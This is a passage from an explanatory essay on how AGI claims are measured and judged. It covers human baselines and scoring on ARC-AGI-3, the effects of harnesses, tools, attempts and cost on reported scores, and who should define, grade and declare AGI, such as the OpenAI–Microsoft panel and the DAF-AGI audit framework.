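| 62% | The same share with all the candidate grids included, many of which never entered the benchmark |
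| 60% | Average for the human panel in ARC Prize's launch table |
| 53% or lower | Outside estimate for the 120 tasks used to rank AI systems |

The 100% is a share of tasks and the 60% is a share of attempts, so both can be true. Suppose ten people try the same five tasks. All ten solve the first task, eight solve the second, six the third, four the fourth and two the fifth. The panel scores 100% because each task was solved by at least two people. But only 30 of the 50 attempts succeeded, so the average person scores 60%, and it's possible that nobody solved all five tasks.

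A system working alone is more comparable to the average person than to the panel. To compare it with the panel, an evaluator would have to run ten systems and count every task that at least two of them solved. The 100% shows that people can do the tasks without special training, which is what ARC Prize set out to establish, but it is misleading on a leaderboard beside the scores of individual AI systems.

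The critique divides the average number of people who solved each ranking task, about 4.8, by the nine or ten who tried it, and so estimates the average at 53% or lower. If only eight people on average had tried each task, the same calculation would give ARC Prize's 60%. The 75% figure is higher partly because it includes the public training tasks, which are easier.

Human scores also depend on the number of tries. In *H-ARC* (2024), a study of online workers on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, people averaged 48% on the evaluation tasks with one try, 60% with two and 64% with three. ARC Prize's launch table gives 64.2% as the average human score on ARC-AGI-1, with a note that all its scores allow two tries. But 64.2% is the result for three tries, so the fair comparison for an AI system with two tries is 60.2%. Some workers dropped out, and depending on how well they would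 have done, the average for three tries could be anywhere from 56% to 69%.

Choosing tasks by whether people can solve them also biases the comparison in people's favour. If a puzzle is kept when at least two of ten testers solve it, one that only one person in ten can solve has a 26% chance of being kept. Some very hard puzzles will therefore get in by luck, and those testers' results will make them look easier than they are. A designer can correct for this by selecting the tasks with one group of people and measuring the baseline with another.

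### Scoring a system against human play

ARC-AGI-3 defines human level in another way, by how many actions a player needs. It consists of 135 games with no instructions, each divided into levels that get harder. ARC Prize recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 people at 414 candidate games, although its announcement of the data gives the number of people as 458. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level.

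ARC Prize again says that people can solve 100% of the games, but in its results for the 25 public games, people finished a total of 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one of the games finished it, while only two of 14 finished another. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. The private games are harder.

A system's score also depends on its efficiency. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and uses the middle person as the baseline. If there are two middle people, it uses the slower one. With h as that person's number of actions and a as the system's, the system's score for the level is

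(h / a)²

ARC Prize squares the ratio of the baseline's actions to the system's, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for a level. It squares the ratio because it considers half credit too generous for such an inefficient solution. A system that beats the baseline can get up to 115% for a level, but no more than 100% for a game. Each level's weight equals its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, and level 3 three times as much. In a game with six levels the weights add up to 21, so a system that fails only the last level can get at most 15/21, or 71%.

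The original baseline was the second-best player's result on each level. ARC Prize changed it after noticing that on at least one level a lucky early choice could determine the best possible result. The new baseline still doesn't represent the average participant, because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. Suppose ten people try a level and five complete it, in 18, 24, 30, 41 and 60 actions. The baseline is 30. The table shows how three systems would score and where they would rank among all ten people, counting a failure as worse than any success and a tie as half a win.

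| Actions the system takes | ARC-AGI-3 score for the level | Percentile among all ten people |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 75th |
| 45 | 44% | 60th |
| 60 | 25% | 55th |

A system can score 25% and still do better than the median participant. Scoring 100% on the whole benchmark is harder than matching an ordinary person, since few people would play every level of every game as efficiently as the typical successful player. If ARC Prize used its usual baseline when it compared Astra with the median person, Astra beat the typical successful player, not just the typical participant, on 96% of the levels.

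momom2, a forum user who read the whole ARC-AGI-3 paper, accuses ARC Prize of choosing a measure that guarantees high human scores and punishes anything below them, and estimates that the average person would get 40 to 80%. That estimate comes from reading graphs, but the published results support the criticism that 100% is not an average person's score. Exactly ten people played each of five public games, and ARC Prize lists how many levels each of them completed. Even if every one of those people had played as efficiently as the baseline, their average score under the AI rules would have been only 67%. Their real average must be lower, because some of them took more actions than the baseline.

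ARC Prize has released step-by-step recordings of all 342 public plays. Anyone could use them to score each participant with the same formula used for AI systems, then report a system's percentile among the participants next to its ARC-AGI-3 score.

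## Deciding which system is being tested

Percentiles describe the system that took the test, and a model's name doesn't fully identify that system. For example, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same set of ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The twelve scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%.

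A model's name may not even identify the network being tested. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that plays the ARC-AGI-3 games using the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Frieder removed parts of the network and stored others at much lower precision so that it could run on limited hardware. In one competition entry, the system also switched to retrained weights after six hours of play.

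A system's mode and instructions can also affect its score. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which ChatGPT sets the reasoning time automatically, so the 57% score might have been different in another mode. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports a change to the benchmark's standard instructions, made because GPT and Gemini models had responded to the old ones differently from other models.

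### What the adapter changed

An ARC-AGI-3 game can last for hundreds of moves. After each one, the harness sends the model a text version of the new screen and prompts it for another action. The model's information about its earlier moves depends on what else the harness sends.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) gave two reasons for the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. First, ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. For example, if Sol worked out on move 12 that a switch opened a distant door, and stepped left to fetch a key first, then on move 13 it would see the step but might have to work out why it had taken it. Second, once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the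 oldest messages, so Sol eventually lost its early moves as well.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it also uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games, so the two settings raised the same model from 28% to 80% of the average human score.

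ARC Prize's "Provider Adapter" harness gives Astra the same two features. With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The notes were unusually good. ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a shorthand for object positions, the rules of the game and the remaining steps in its plan. Even so, Astra did much worse with notes alone than with the Provider Adapter.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Gain in points | Cost, standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, adapter (nearest $1,000) |
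|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Effort changed the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness and by about three with the adapter. The score in the bottom row still rose by more than 60 points with the adapter, even though a model that does no private reasoning leaves the adapter none to preserve. Retained reasoning probably isn't the whole explanation, and the fuller record of the conversation may matter just as much.

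The gap persisted in the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with an adapter, according to the news site Paktechstan's account of the results ARC Prize released on December 4.

### Which figure is the fair one

ARC Prize publishes both figures because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, with all the information needed to solve each game. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions.

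The standard figure is also the one to compare with older results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW, like many others, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the first came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. The mistake is easy to make because ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column.

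OpenAI argues for the adapter on the grounds that its models are trained and deployed to keep their reasoning, so a test that discards the reasoning measures a system its customers don't use. When the comparison is with people, a stronger argument is that ARC Prize's human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, even though they had no scratch pad.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts much of OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allows general-purpose settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark. He rules out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He thinks companies can use different settings in a comparison as long as they report the settings and the cost.

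The headline claim about Opus 5 also compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that appears to come from the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished but sends to companies' servers for testing. With the same harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the two sets were not equally hard for it. Comparing 38.3% with 30.2% therefore can't establish that OpenAI's settings put Sol ahead, though they may well have.

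Chollet's rule exists because a harness can contain its designers' intelligence. The Decoder reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. An evaluator can check any harness by trying it on tasks its designers have never seen. The adapter does well on this check, because Astra got its 99.9% on semi-private games. Adding tools to a harness doesn't always help. Tufa Labs, which won ARC Prize's first milestone prize for open-source ARC-AGI-3 entries, found that hand-crafted tools made its model play worse.

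The choice of harness can also change which model comes first. In Paktechstan's figures, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra 81.2% to 70.3% with the standard harness. In ARC Prize's table, which seems to use adapter results for both, Astra leads 100% to 97.7%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gains the most, from 49.8% to 97.5%. An identical interface evidently suits some models better than others, which weakens the claim that the interface is neutral.

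The adapter figure is fairer for claiming that a system matches people, because people keep their train of thought and the adapter contains no knowledge about the games. But it measures Astra combined with OpenAI's context management, so a developer who runs Astra without those features shouldn't expect the same performance.

### Tools and "capability contortions"

Hendrycks and colleagues would be stricter. They turn tools off in many of the AGI Score's tests to rule out "compensatory strategies", or capability contortions. Their two main examples of these strategies are using very long inputs and searching the web.

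A very long input can make up for missing long-term memory, but rereading it takes a lot of computation, and the method stops working when a job produces weeks of material. Web search can make up for unreliable recall by supplying public facts that the model gets wrong, but it has no record of what a particular user told the system yesterday. If an evaluator leaves both workarounds on, the system may appear to have a good memory on short tests and then fail in a long job.

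Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, which is what users deal with, and give people the same tools.

This can favor one side, because the same tool can help it much more than the other. In one test, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game. Most adults can't program, so the same tool would barely improve their scores. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare them with the results of its human tests.

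Tools can also make a test useless. With a calculator, nearly everyone gets simple arithmetic right, so the scores no longer measure the ability to calculate.

The stricter approach has its own difficulty, because the grader has to decide what counts as a tool. A grader can disconnect a search engine, but taking a long input is part of how the model works, so the grader can't switch it off and has to design the test around it. The AGI Score does this by putting 48 hours' worth of other material between learning and testing. People use workarounds too. Someone who remembers a shopping list by making up a story about it is compensating for a weak memory for lists, and psychologists wouldn't take points off for that.

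Evaluators should test a system both with and without tools when possible. If it scores 90% on factual questions with search and 50% without, readers can see how much it depends on search and decide which score matters to them. A single unlabeled score is much less useful. AGI Society does label Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, as a result "with tools".

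### A system that keeps notes in a file

Suppose a system reads a list of 15 words on Monday and saves it in a file. The session ends with the network unchanged. On Tuesday, the harness gives the system the file in a new session, and the system names all 15 words. Does it have long-term memory?

Under the AGI Score it does not, because the grader turns external tools off, and without the file the system can't name the words. A developer might object that the file is built into the product and so isn't external. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably reply that the system is looking the words up. They do allow a system to store memories outside the original network, in a separate module such as a small set of extra weights that keeps adjusting to new experiences. Such a module differs only in degree from a file that the system updates and consults automatically, and graders could reasonably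 disagree about cases in between.

Under DeepMind's approach, the answer depends on whether the evaluator counts the file as part of the system or as a tool.

| Rule | What people may use | The system's result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Score | Not applicable (fixed pass mark) | Can't name the words | No long-term storage |
| DeepMind, file as part of the system | Their own memories | 15 of 15 | Better than nearly everyone |
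| DeepMind, file as a tool | A notebook | 15 of 15 | About the same as most people |

The third row is the more literal reading of "the same tools", but it makes the test nearly worthless. Almost everyone with a notebook would get every word right by copying from it, so the system's percentile would not measure memory.

Harder tasks would be more informative under any of these rules. The evaluator could ask on Tuesday about something that hadn't seemed worth writing down, such as a passing joke the user made. People remember some such details without trying, but a system that saves only selected notes has lost them. The evaluator could also test a skill that improves with practice and is hard to put into words.

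A third possibility is to increase the amount of material. If the system writes 100 words of notes an hour for eight hours a day, after a year it will have 292,000 words, or roughly 390,000 tokens, the pieces of words by which companies charge. TNW gives Astra's price as $10 per million input tokens, so reading the whole file would then cost about $3.90 at the start of every session. After two and a half years the file would exceed 720,000 words, about the most that some current models can take in at once. The system would then have to search the file, and it might not detect that a search was needed.

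ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence that even very good notes lose a lot of information. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with its own notes and 98.6% with the adapter. However, the two harnesses may differ in other ways, and a game is much shorter than a week of work. Files can also hold a great deal. Frieder's agents save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs in files that remain when the model's input is cleared. With a much less famous model than Astra, they scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won first place for a paper in the same competition, avoided having to choose what to write down by keeping a complete history that the model can search with code.

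A test of whether an AI system matches people is most informative when the evaluator counts the file as part of the system, compares the system with people using their own memories, and includes the harder tasks. The evaluator should also publish the system's score without the file, because a system that needs the file will fail wherever a customer doesn't allow saved notes, perhaps for privacy reasons.

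### Attempts, effort and cost

The number of attempts can change a score as much as a harness can. If a system has probability q of solving a task on each independent attempt, and any success in k attempts counts, its chance of getting credit is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.4, this is 40% for one attempt, 64% for two and 92% for five. If the system makes five attempts and chooses one to submit, that choice is part of its performance. If the grader checks all five against the answer key and counts any correct one, people should also get five attempts.

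Testing many settings and publishing the best result is a milder version of the same problem. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once and not average across runs. Astra's 99.9% is the best of six adapter results that average 98.3%, so choosing the best one makes little difference here. But the figures in circulation don't all come from the same run. The finding that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels comes from the adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%.

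Effort settings can mislead buyers too. After Astra's launch, OpenAI raised Sol's published score on ExploitBench, a security test, from 5.5% to 11.5%. TNW reports that the higher score came from a reasoning level OpenAI doesn't sell. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves "benchmaxxing". Evaluators can rule it out by fixing the settings before they see any results.

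Speed counts toward the AGI Score but not toward DeepMind's result, and cost counts toward neither, so a system could match people on every ability while costing a thousand times as much as a person.

On ARC-AGI-3, Astra cost roughly ten times as much per game as a person, or more. The benchmark has 110 games that are not public. Astra's 99.9% run cost $171 per game if it included all of them, and more if it included fewer. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. It also prices the energy a person's brain uses at electricity rates, which comes to less than a tenth of a cent per game. The fee is the better comparison for anyone deciding whether to hire a person or run a model.

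Reducing reasoning effort can raise the cost of a run. With the standard harness, Astra cost almost twice as much with no reasoning effort as with the maximum, probably because it makes many more moves when it hasn't worked out how a game works. The harness also affects speed. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, and adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast overall.

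Spending limits can affect which system does best. ARC Prize's policy sets a maximum of $10,000 per run, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says it shows only systems that cost less than that. All twelve of Astra's runs cost more than $10,000. If ARC Prize had stopped each run at that amount, Astra's scores would almost certainly have been lower. An evaluator should apply one limit to every system, or publish scores at several budgets so that readers can find the one they can afford.

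### What a report must state

A reader needs the following details to know what an evaluator tested. The right-hand column gives them for Astra's 99.9%.

| Detail | Astra's 99.9% |
|---|---|
| Exact model and version | GPT-6 Astra |
| Tasks | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games |
| Harness and instructions | Provider Adapter, with ARC Prize's published configuration |
| Tools | None beyond the actions in the game |
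| What the system keeps between requests and sessions | Private reasoning, with summaries of long conversations |
| Reasoning effort | High |
| Attempts, and how the evaluator chose the result | One run, the best of six effort levels |
| Cost and time | $18,817 at list prices; ARC Prize's post gives no running time for this run |

A cognitive profile should use the same configuration for all ten abilities. The system may reason longer on a hard problem or open its notes without the evaluator's intervention, because that is part of what it can do. An evaluator who turns search on for general knowledge and switches to a faster mode for the speed tests is picking the best configuration for each ability, and no single configuration would give a user all ten results.

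## Choosing who gives the verdict

Greg Brockman hedged when he said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached it and that "it might be about this model", GPT-6 Astra (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). But he left it "up to the reader to decide" (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but this hadn't happened. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

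On September 6, Jensen Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" in reply to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. He didn't define AGI in that reply, but in March he had defined it on Lex Fridman's podcast as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). R&D World adds that the company could be an app that is briefly popular and then "kind of dies away", and that Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that, on an earnings call shortly before Astra's release, he called the AGI milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks.

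Both men had a financial interest in the answer. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), and the GPUs in that headline are Nvidia's. The AI Now Institute argues that promises of imminent AGI are central to how AI companies attract investment. These financial interests are a reason to want a judge with less at stake, though they don't make the claims false.

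### What the AGI Society found

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal, replied on September 10. It pointed out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, so it compared the public evidence about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. Its table lists each test, what it evaluates and how Astra did. The first two rows are Alan Turing's imitation game, which tests for human-like conversation, and the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain from its design. For both, the entry is "Prior GPT evidence", which apparently means results from earlier GPT models.

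The AGI Society found evidence in Astra's results of several proposed components of general intelligence, but nobody had directly tested Astra on others. It also stated that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Its comparison therefore neither confirms nor refutes Huang's claim, but it does show how much testing was still missing when he made it.

The comparison includes a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They would count success on eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Roytburg presents the list as a concrete version of the "well-educated adult" standard, but hardly any well-educated adults could write such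 a screenplay.

Marcus used this list to answer Huang, whom he accused of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". But he is one of the 33 people who wrote the AGI Score paper, which uses a different standard. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticises him for switching standards and notes that the list comes from a bet. The criticism is fair. Sceptics can also have a stake in the answer, though theirs is mostly reputational.

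### Three jobs and who could do them

Reaching a verdict involves writing the definition, grading the system's answers and declaring the result. Huang declared a result without writing a definition or grading any answers. ARC Prize graded Astra on ARC-AGI-3 but didn't declare a result. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there wasn't yet enough evidence for AGI, according to The Next Web.

Each job calls for different strengths. The table compares six candidates.

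| Candidate | Knowledge | Access to the system | Interest in the answer | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Know their own systems best | Complete | Sales, investment, contracts | Supplying access and raw results |
| Academics | Strong on test design and human samples | Often the public version only | Reputation, grants, sometimes company ties | Writing the definition |
| Non-profit evaluators | Strong on the tests they run | Depends on the developer's cooperation | Funding, and wanting their own tests to matter | Grading |
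| Government institutes | Varies, often strongest on security | By agreement or by law | National prestige, regulation | Grading that requires secrecy |
| Expert panels | Depends on the members | Depends on their terms | Depends on who appoints and pays them | Declaring the result |
| Anyone with the published criteria | Uneven | Public version only | Varied | Checking other people's grading |

A financial interest does the most damage when the definition is being written, because a biased definition affects every later result, even if the grading is perfect. For example, Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system stores memories in its network or writes them in a scratchpad, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt. Under the AGI Score, that detail can decide whether a system gets any of the ten points for long-term memory storage. Brockman may well be right, and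 DeepMind's approach is closer to his view. But his company sells a system that relies on written notes, so he shouldn't be the one to decide.

For grading, access matters more. A developer can run its system thousands of times and read the system's private reasoning, while an academic may have only a customer's account. Developers could do much of the grading if outsiders could repeat it, but that depends on when an outside tester can be trusted, which is a separate subject.

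Declaring the result should take the least expertise. If the definition requires a system to beat the human median on all ten abilities, and a grader has published the ten percentiles with their margins of error, anyone can tell whether the system passed. If declaring the result takes a lot of judgement, the definition or the grading is probably unfinished.

Governments have so far stayed out of this last job, and neither the US review process nor the European Commission's tests for AGI. Brockman told reporters that the US government had reviewed Astra before its release and asked for no changes. But Constantin points out that the review was voluntary and that its framework expressly disclaims official approval before release. The European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

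Investors lose money when they are wrong, so they have a reason to judge AI carefully, but market prices don't directly measure a system's abilities. On the first trading day after Huang's post, shares in the cloud company CoreWeave rose 15% and Nvidia's fell 2%. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many other things, and that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, give clearer evidence because they should rise if people expect much faster growth. Astra barely changed those rates, which is evidence about how much growth investors expect. But a system could match people on all ten abilities and still be too expensive, or spread too slowly, to change the economy much.

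### The OpenAI and Microsoft panel

OpenAI and Microsoft had to decide who would judge whether OpenAI had reached AGI, because money in their contract depended on the verdict. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to enforce. According to documents that the news site The Information described in 2024, the companies later agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A system could pass this test without long-term memory, or fail it despite matching people on every ability.

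Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Under a new agreement announced on October 28, any declaration of AGI by OpenAI would "be verified by an independent expert panel" (OpenAI, 2025).

The announcement doesn't name the panel's members or specify who would choose them, what test they would apply, what access they would have or whether they would publish their reasons. The panel's stated role was only to verify a declaration that OpenAI had already made. The announcement gives it no power to examine a system on its own initiative, so it would have had nothing to rule on if OpenAI had built an AGI without declaring it.

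A positive verdict would have ended the revenue-sharing agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise lasted through 2030. Microsoft would have kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whatever the verdict.

OpenAI therefore had reasons to want a yes and Microsoft a no, although Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI and would have shared in its gains. Opposed interests can help a panel, because each side has a reason to look for faults in the other's evidence. But they protect only the two companies, and the public would have learned little about the system's abilities from a verdict based on an unpublished definition.

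In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the contract. Under the new terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", according to OpenAI (2026). Willison infers that the AGI clause is dead, and reports that The Verge concluded the same. They are very likely right, since the payments no longer depend on a verdict, but OpenAI's announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel.

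Neither company appears to have named a panel member, and OpenAI released Astra more than four months after the amendment. So when Brockman said he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, he probably put no payment at risk and triggered no review. The arrangement was weak as a public safeguard because the two companies could rewrite it whenever a verdict became inconvenient for both.

### Letting anyone grade

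Hendrycks and colleagues take the opposite approach, writing that the AGI Score's tasks can be "manually assessed by anyone". Nobody has to appoint a panel, and no company can abolish the process. Anyone who doubts a score can put the same kinds of questions to the system. Open grading also makes errors easier to find. Outsiders could spot the apparent addition error in GPT-5's early total only because Hendrycks and colleagues published the score for each component.

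The weakness is that graders may disagree, and there is almost no evidence about how often they do. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how closely two graders agreed, and nobody appears to have published a second, independent grading of GPT-5. Such a study would be fairly cheap. Two people would grade the same system independently, then compare their decisions component by component.

Comparing only the totals would be misleading. Suppose, for simplicity, that a test has 50 components worth two points each and two graders reach these decisions.

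| | Second grader passes it | Second grader fails it |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes it | 25 | 6 |
| First grader fails it | 4 | 15 |

The first grader passes 31 components and gives the system 62%. The second passes 29 and gives it 58%. The graders disagree about ten components, a fifth of the test, but their totals are close because most of those disagreements cancel out.

Some of their agreement is also due to chance. If the two graders made their decisions at random but passed the same numbers of components, they would both pass a component 0.62 × 0.58 = 36% of the time and both fail it 0.38 × 0.42 = 16% of the time, for an agreement of 52%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

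κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. The graders' agreement is a little over halfway between chance and perfect, which is too low for a score that important decisions depend on.

Using more graders helps if their mistakes are independent. If three graders are each right on about 80% of disputed components, the majority will be right on about 90%. But adding graders won't help if they all misread the same vague instruction. The largest disagreements may be over what counts as part of the system. If one grader includes a file of notes and another treats it as an external tool, their scores for long-term storage could differ by the full ten points however carefully they both work, and only a clearer definition can fix that.

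Open grading also lets a company choose its grader after seeing the scores. Suppose ten honest graders score a system, and their scores average 90% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of the ten will typically be about 96%. A company that quoted only that grader could claim to have passed a 95% threshold, even though the average score was five points below it. To prevent this, graders could register before they begin, and readers could ignore any score that wasn't part of a registered set.

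Graders' opinions of a company can also affect their decisions, especially on components with no numerical requirement, such as musical judgment. An organiser can reduce this effect by removing company names from written answers and mixing in answers from people. If graders give higher scores when the organiser puts the names back, the names are influencing the scores.

### Auditing the definition

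*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (J. E. Aguilera Briones, June 2026) presents the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI), a way to examine a definition before anyone uses it. The framework is meant for people who have to decide whether to adopt somebody else's definition, such as officials writing a regulation.

DAF-AGI has two parts. In the first, an assessor uses five criteria to rate how suitable a definition is for settling public disputes. The ratings are ordinal, so they rank definitions without measuring how far apart they are. The assessor has to apply the same procedure to every definition and make each definition's hidden choices explicit, such as which people it compares a system with, on which tasks and under what conditions.

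The second part audits the power behind the definition. It covers who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify the result and who can revise the definition later. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that an author's profiting from a particular verdict doesn't make a definition false, but does make it less suitable as a public standard. It compares such a definition to a safety standard written by the company that has to follow it.

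To demonstrate the framework, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence came from sources published in 2024 and 2025, before Astra. The verdict depended on what each family of definitions counts as an achievement.

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | AGI |
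| Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence from the labour market |
| Place in a scheme of capabilities | Not AGI |
| Profile of mental abilities | Not AGI |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not AGI |
| Nothing, because AGI isn't a yes-or-no matter | No verdict |

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "many". The claim uses the AGI Score's comparison with a well-educated adult but doesn't require the system to match that adult on every ability. A reader who recognises the comparison could easily assume the system has passed the full test.

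The main limitation, acknowledged in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, is that Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, rated them and ran the demonstration alone. Aguilera Briones writes that other people still need to apply the framework and compare their ratings. Until they do, the ratings on the five criteria are one researcher's judgement. The audit is more useful in the meantime, because its answers are mostly facts that anyone can look up. The table applies the audit's questions to three cases.

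| Audit question | Huang's claim | The 2025 panel | The AGI Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the definition? | He gave none in September | OpenAI and Microsoft, in a private contract | 33 researchers, mostly at universities |
| What do they stand to gain? | Chip sales, and a stake in OpenAI | Revenue and research rights | Mainly reputation, though some work for AI companies |
| Who certifies the result? | Huang | The panel, if OpenAI declared AGI | Anyone |
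| Can outsiders verify it? | No | Not from anything published | Yes, if the grader publishes the answers |
| Who can revise the definition? | Huang | OpenAI and Microsoft | The researchers who wrote it |

If a government writes a company's definition into law by name, the company could later change what the law means by revising the definition. Aguilera Briones uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for an institution's ability to contest, certify and revise the definitions it takes from others. In practice, a regulator could copy a dated version of the company's definition into its own rules and decide for itself when to update it.

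### When a developer writes the yardstick

The same audit calls the independence of DeepMind's framework into question, since Google sells Gemini models that the framework would measure. The AGI Score is more independent, but by less than it first appears. None of the 33 people behind it lists Google, OpenAI or Anthropic as an affiliation, but one works at LG AI Research, which builds language models, and another is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who lists MIT.

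Some of DeepMind's choices would help today's systems. Leaving out speed and treating long-term memory as one ability would both have raised GPT-5's AGI Score, and judging memory by results favours the note-keeping products that many companies now sell. But DeepMind gives reasons for these choices that don't depend on its products, and the choices would also help its competitors.

Other choices make the standard harder to meet, such as setting a separate threshold for each ability. DeepMind also paid outsiders to design new tests and wants an independent body to audit the tasks. A company looking for an easy way to declare AGI would probably not have made these choices.

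Researchers at the company have also published results that favour a competitor. On Humanity's First Exam, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was more consistent than Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon. This is encouraging but weak evidence of impartiality, because outsiders can't know whether the company has held back other results.

DeepMind's conflict of interest would become serious if the company also collected the human scores and graded the systems. It could build the private tasks, choose the human sample, run Gemini with its preferred harness and announce that Gemini had passed, and outsiders could check very little of this. It could also revise the list of abilities after seeing where Gemini fell short. The framework is much easier to trust if DeepMind settles on a version before testing begins, other people collect the human scores and grade the systems, and any later change to the list comes with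 results under both versions.

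## Making an outside evaluation credible

Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks in their framework and the results, so that other researchers can trust the findings. Their one sentence on this doesn't specify who would do the audit, who would pay for it or what the auditor would need to see. Governments, evaluators and AI companies published more detailed guidance in 2025 and 2026. They wrote much of it for tests of whether AI systems are dangerous, but most of the advice applies equally to a claim that a system matches people.

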